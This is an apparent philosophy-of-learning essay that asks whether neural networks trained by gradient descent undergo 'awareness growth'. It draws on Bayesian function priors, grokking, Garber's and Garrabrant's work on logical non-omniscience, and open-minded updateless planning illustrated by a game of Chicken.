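A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has a fixed set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible internal states, and its design determines how it responds to each input in each state. If brains are finite machines, people also have a fixed set of possible states. Mahtani's visitor realizes that there may be another tenant only after hearing singing, but the visitor's brain was always capable of entering the state of having that thought. If a fixed set of possible states ruled out awareness growth, nobody would ever have experienced it, so the argument seems to prove too much.

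Perfors would accept the result but deny that it is a problem, because every learner, even one that adds hypotheses by some rule, has a fixed latent space. The interesting questions that remain are how much the built-in space contains and how the learner searches it.

A defender of the argument about networks can add that the prior contains much more information than the fixed set of functions. A learner with a uniform prior over the network's functions would do no better than chance on new inputs.

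The prior also indicates how much evidence a discovery takes, which we couldn't work out just from knowing that a machine is finite. A function f that fits the data has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the data. This exceeds one half only when P(S) is below 2P(f). The copying function with seven outputs has a prior probability of about 10⁻²⁸, so P(S) must be below 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for its posterior to pass one half.

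This reply supports the importance of the prior, but the objection still applies to one inference. The fact that some state of a learner would encode a possibility doesn't show that the learner was aware of it. If it did, the visitor would have been aware of the other tenant all along, and "aware" would no longer distinguish the visitor from the tenant's friends.

### New images, new outputs and new layers

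The function space also depends on how we describe the network. Mingard and colleagues represent each function by its list of labels for 100 images, which they call a coarse-graining of the functions on all possible images. Two networks with the same list may follow quite different rules on other images.

Adding a 101st image splits each of the 2¹⁰⁰ lists in two. A network with given weights already assigns a label to the new image, so the probabilities of the two new lists add up to the probability of the old one. The finest description is a complete function, which labels all of the roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images (784 pixels, each with 256 shades of grey). The probabilities of the complete functions determine the probabilities of all the coarser lists.

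Changing the network itself changes the function space. Suppose a network sorts pictures into "cat" and "canine", and an engineer replaces its two outputs with three, for "cat", "dog" and "wolf". Because random initialization treats all outputs alike, the prior probability that a given picture gets the label "cat" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about cats. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 1/2 and divided the other half between dogs and wolves.

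Adding an input can have a similar effect, changing the prior probabilities of functions of the old inputs even when the new input carries no information. If the threshold unit has a third input that is always +1, with its own random weight w₃, its sum becomes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + (b + w₃). The constant part is now the sum of two random numbers, so it outweighs the other terms more often, and the prior probability of "always +1" rises from 1/12 to 7/48.

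Adding a layer to a network can enlarge the support of its prior over functions. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, so its prior gives XOR probability zero, and conditioning on more data cannot change that. If we put a hidden layer with two ReLU neurons in front of the unit, a whole region of weights computes XOR, so the new prior gives it positive probability.

The natural reply is that the engineer, not the network, made these changes. For one architecture with fixed inputs and outputs, the finest description gives a single space, and training never leaves it. This seems right and covers nearly all the experiments on P_SGD ≈ P_B, but it doesn't cover a learner that changes its own architecture. A defender could move to a larger space that includes every architecture the learner might reach, much as Perfors puts a typewriter and its interchangeable keyboards in one space. But initialization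 supplies no probabilities for changes of architecture, so somebody has to add them. If they choose those probabilities by looking at what the learner ends up doing, the prior loses its independent content and the charge of triviality applies again.

### A prior that no network holds

A new network has one setting of the weights, and with that setting it computes one function. It can't look up P(f) for any function f or compare f with the alternatives. It therefore has no opinion about the functions in its prior, unlike a doctor who gives a disease a probability of 45%.

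A defender can reply that conditioning doesn't require anyone to hold the prior. Each network that guess-and-check accepts represents only one function, but the distribution of functions across all accepted networks follows Bayes' rule exactly. If each function appears about as often among SGD-trained networks as among accepted ones, then training is approximately Bayesian in this sense too.

The reply works, but it makes the update a fact about a population of networks. When a single network learns a rule, nothing inside it needs to correspond to a probability that rises from P(f) to P(f)/P(S). This is a good reason to distinguish the claim that training approximates conditioning from the claim that the network revises its beliefs.

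### Learning without new evidence

Grokking raises a further problem, because a network keeps improving during training although the training set, and therefore the posterior, stays the same. The late steps look more like working out what the evidence already implied than like responding to evidence.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for learning the logical consequences of what one already believes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A proposition must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Real reasoners are not logically omniscient, because they don't know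 all the consequences of their beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good had already recognized the difficulty and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners.

The problem also affects ordinary science. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) discusses an example from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Since the anomaly e was already certain, P(e) = 1 and P(e|h) = 1 for the new theory h, so Bayes' rule gives P(h|e) = P(h), and the evidence seems to provide no support. Garber answers that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that h entails e, which is a logical fact.

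He compares two ways for a Bayesian to learn such a fact. One is to set P(e|h) to 1 and adjust everything else until the probabilities are consistent again. This doesn't determine how the probability of h should change. Suppose h has a probability of 0.3 and "h and e" has a probability of 0.2. The two must become equal, but we could lower the first to 0.2, raise the second to 0.3 or raise both to 0.4, so the discovery could count against the theory, make no difference or support it. The method also changes nothing in Einstein's case, since P(e|h) was already 1.

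Garber prefers to treat "h entails e" as another sentence that can be true or false, and to condition on it. Suppose h has a probability of 0.3, and "h entails e" has a probability of 0.5 if h is true and 0.2 if h is false. Learning that h entails e then raises the probability of h to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.14), or about 52%, even though e was already known.

To allow this, Garber gives up on one complete language for all of science. He thinks of Bayesian methods as a pocket calculator into which we enter only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, without their inner structure. He requires that anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" also be certain of B. He then proves that a consistent set of probabilities can satisfy this rule and still leave practically every such entailment uncertain. But Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches of this kind can't solve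 the problem of old evidence and that a straightforward classical solution exists.

Garber's method is the best way to defend the claim that every discovery is an update. An observer could assign a probability to the sentence "training on these data will end at f" and condition on the outcome of each step. But this requires a different prior from P(f), because it concerns what a computation will produce. The observer can get this prior from the initial weight distribution only if they can already work out what training does with each starting point. The defence therefore keeps the conclusion but replaces the second premise.

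Garrabrant and colleagues model working things out without requiring consistency at every moment. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if a statement is true. A theorem prover proves more statements each day. The prices pass their test if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

Suppose a share pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, and its price stays at 30 cents for all the large values of n that nobody has had time to compute. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly selling these shares. Prices that pass the test must therefore settle near 10 cents, which corresponds to a sensible 10% probability for a digit that hasn't been calculated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce prices that pass.

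The prices become fully consistent only in the limit. On a given day, the program may price A above B even though A implies B, because the theorem prover hasn't found the proof yet. The changes in its prices from one day to the next therefore don't generally come from conditioning a single consistent prior. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full-length account, calls the result theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical", since the program wastes resources and most of its guarantees have poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

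This shows that a limited reasoner can improve its opinions by computation alone, in a principled way that isn't conditioning, though it shouldn't be taken as a description of gradient descent. A defender of P_SGD ≈ P_B can accept this, since the claim is only about where training ends, not how it gets there. The network's final function may then have the right probability given the data, even though its sudden appearance at step 10,000 was not an update on anything.

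### Three ways to describe a discovery

The first option is to say that a network with a fixed architecture never undergoes awareness growth. This is right if the possibilities are the functions in the prior's support. It is also the most useful description for someone studying the network from outside, who can write down the function space, estimate probabilities in it and predict how much data the network needs to learn a given function. But it doesn't describe the learner's own position before the discovery, since the function is in the space both before and after the network learns it.

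One could also follow Perfors and say that the explicit space grows while the latent space stays fixed. This fits people well, but it is harder to apply to a network that only classifies images, because such a network doesn't compare hypotheses. If its explicit space contains only the function it currently computes, that space has one member both before and after training, so it doesn't grow.

The idea has more content on a looser reading, which counts a function as explicit if the network can reach it by changing only its last layer. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two ReLU neurons that start out as max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁). The last layer can then produce four functions: the two constants, x₁ and −x₁. Suppose training changes the neurons to max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero whenever the inputs are equal. The last layer can now produce eight functions,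 including XOR, although the latent space has not changed.

But the network has also lost x₁ and −x₁, which are not among the eight, because the new features can't tell (1, 1) from (−1, −1). Philosophical accounts of awareness growth assume that the old possibilities remain and that new ones join or divide them. When a network's features change, one set of possibilities can instead replace another, so "growth" only partly describes the change, even on this reading.

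The remaining option is to reject the Bayesian description because training doesn't choose functions in proportion to the prior. Scherlis and Belrose give up the exact version for real networks, and the results on initialization, grokking and the order of the data are evidence against the description in some settings. Rejecting it doesn't mean that networks undergo awareness growth, because a learner can move within a fixed set of functions by a rule other than Bayes', as the learner that always chose "x₁ or x₂" did. The rejection can also be partial, since the posterior nearly matched the trained networks on clean MNIST labels.

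These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. The first is about which functions are possible, Perfors's distinction is about which of them the learner can use, and the rejection is about the rule for moving from one function to another. One can consistently hold that the prior's support never grows, that the usable part of it changes, and that SGD follows the prior only roughly. The descriptions do conflict when someone argues from the fixed support that the learner needs no rule for handling new possibilities.

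### Plans made before the discovery

Whether a learner needs such a rule matters in practice when it has to plan ahead. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study "updateless" agents, which choose a complete plan at the outset, judge it by their initial prior and keep to it whatever they observe. Keeping to a plan can benefit an agent when others can predict what it will do. If every discovery is a case of conditioning, the initial prior already covers it and a good plan includes instructions for it, but a plan has no instructions for a possibility the agent hadn't thought of.

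In the example, two drivers head towards each other in a game of Chicken, and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her plan perfectly and moves first. If she plans to dare whatever happens, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1. She gets −10 if they crash. Alice therefore plans always to dare.

Now suppose that some opponents are crazy and dare regardless of her plan. If Alice starts with a probability p that her opponent is one of them, always daring has an average payoff of −10p and being ready to swerve has one of −1, so she should be ready to swerve if p is above 1/10. With p = 0.2, for example, always daring averages −2. This is ordinary planning with a prior, and Alice never needs to revise the plan.

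The difficulty arises if Alice first thinks of crazy opponents when she sees the other car keep coming. A closed-minded agent ignores the idea and dares, which is disastrous if the opponent is crazy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the beginning, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the plan that would have been best under that prior. Macé and colleagues stress that this revision is not conditioning. Alice sets a new prior over a longer list of possibilities, and her old prior doesn't determine it. Reverse Bayesianism would determine at most part of the new prior.

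Open-mindedness can be exploited. A normal opponent who knows how Alice thinks can dare in order to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal under the agent's improved prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They would accept the exploitation. They are concerned, in part, that an early AI system might commit to a plan before it has thought of the possibilities that matter.

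A fixed latent space doesn't help Alice, because her plan covered only the possibilities she had in mind. It didn't cover a crazy opponent, even though her brain could always have represented one, just as some setting of a network's weights always encodes the function that training later finds. An agent could avoid the problem only by planning with the whole latent space and its probabilities. For a large network, this would mean using a prior that the network doesn't represent and that even its designers can estimate only roughly.

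An outside observer can predict which functions training is likely to find without a rule for awareness growth, as long as the architecture stays the same and P_SGD stays close to P_B. But an agent that plans with a shorter list of functions than its architecture allows needs such a rule, even if its training was perfectly Bayesian.
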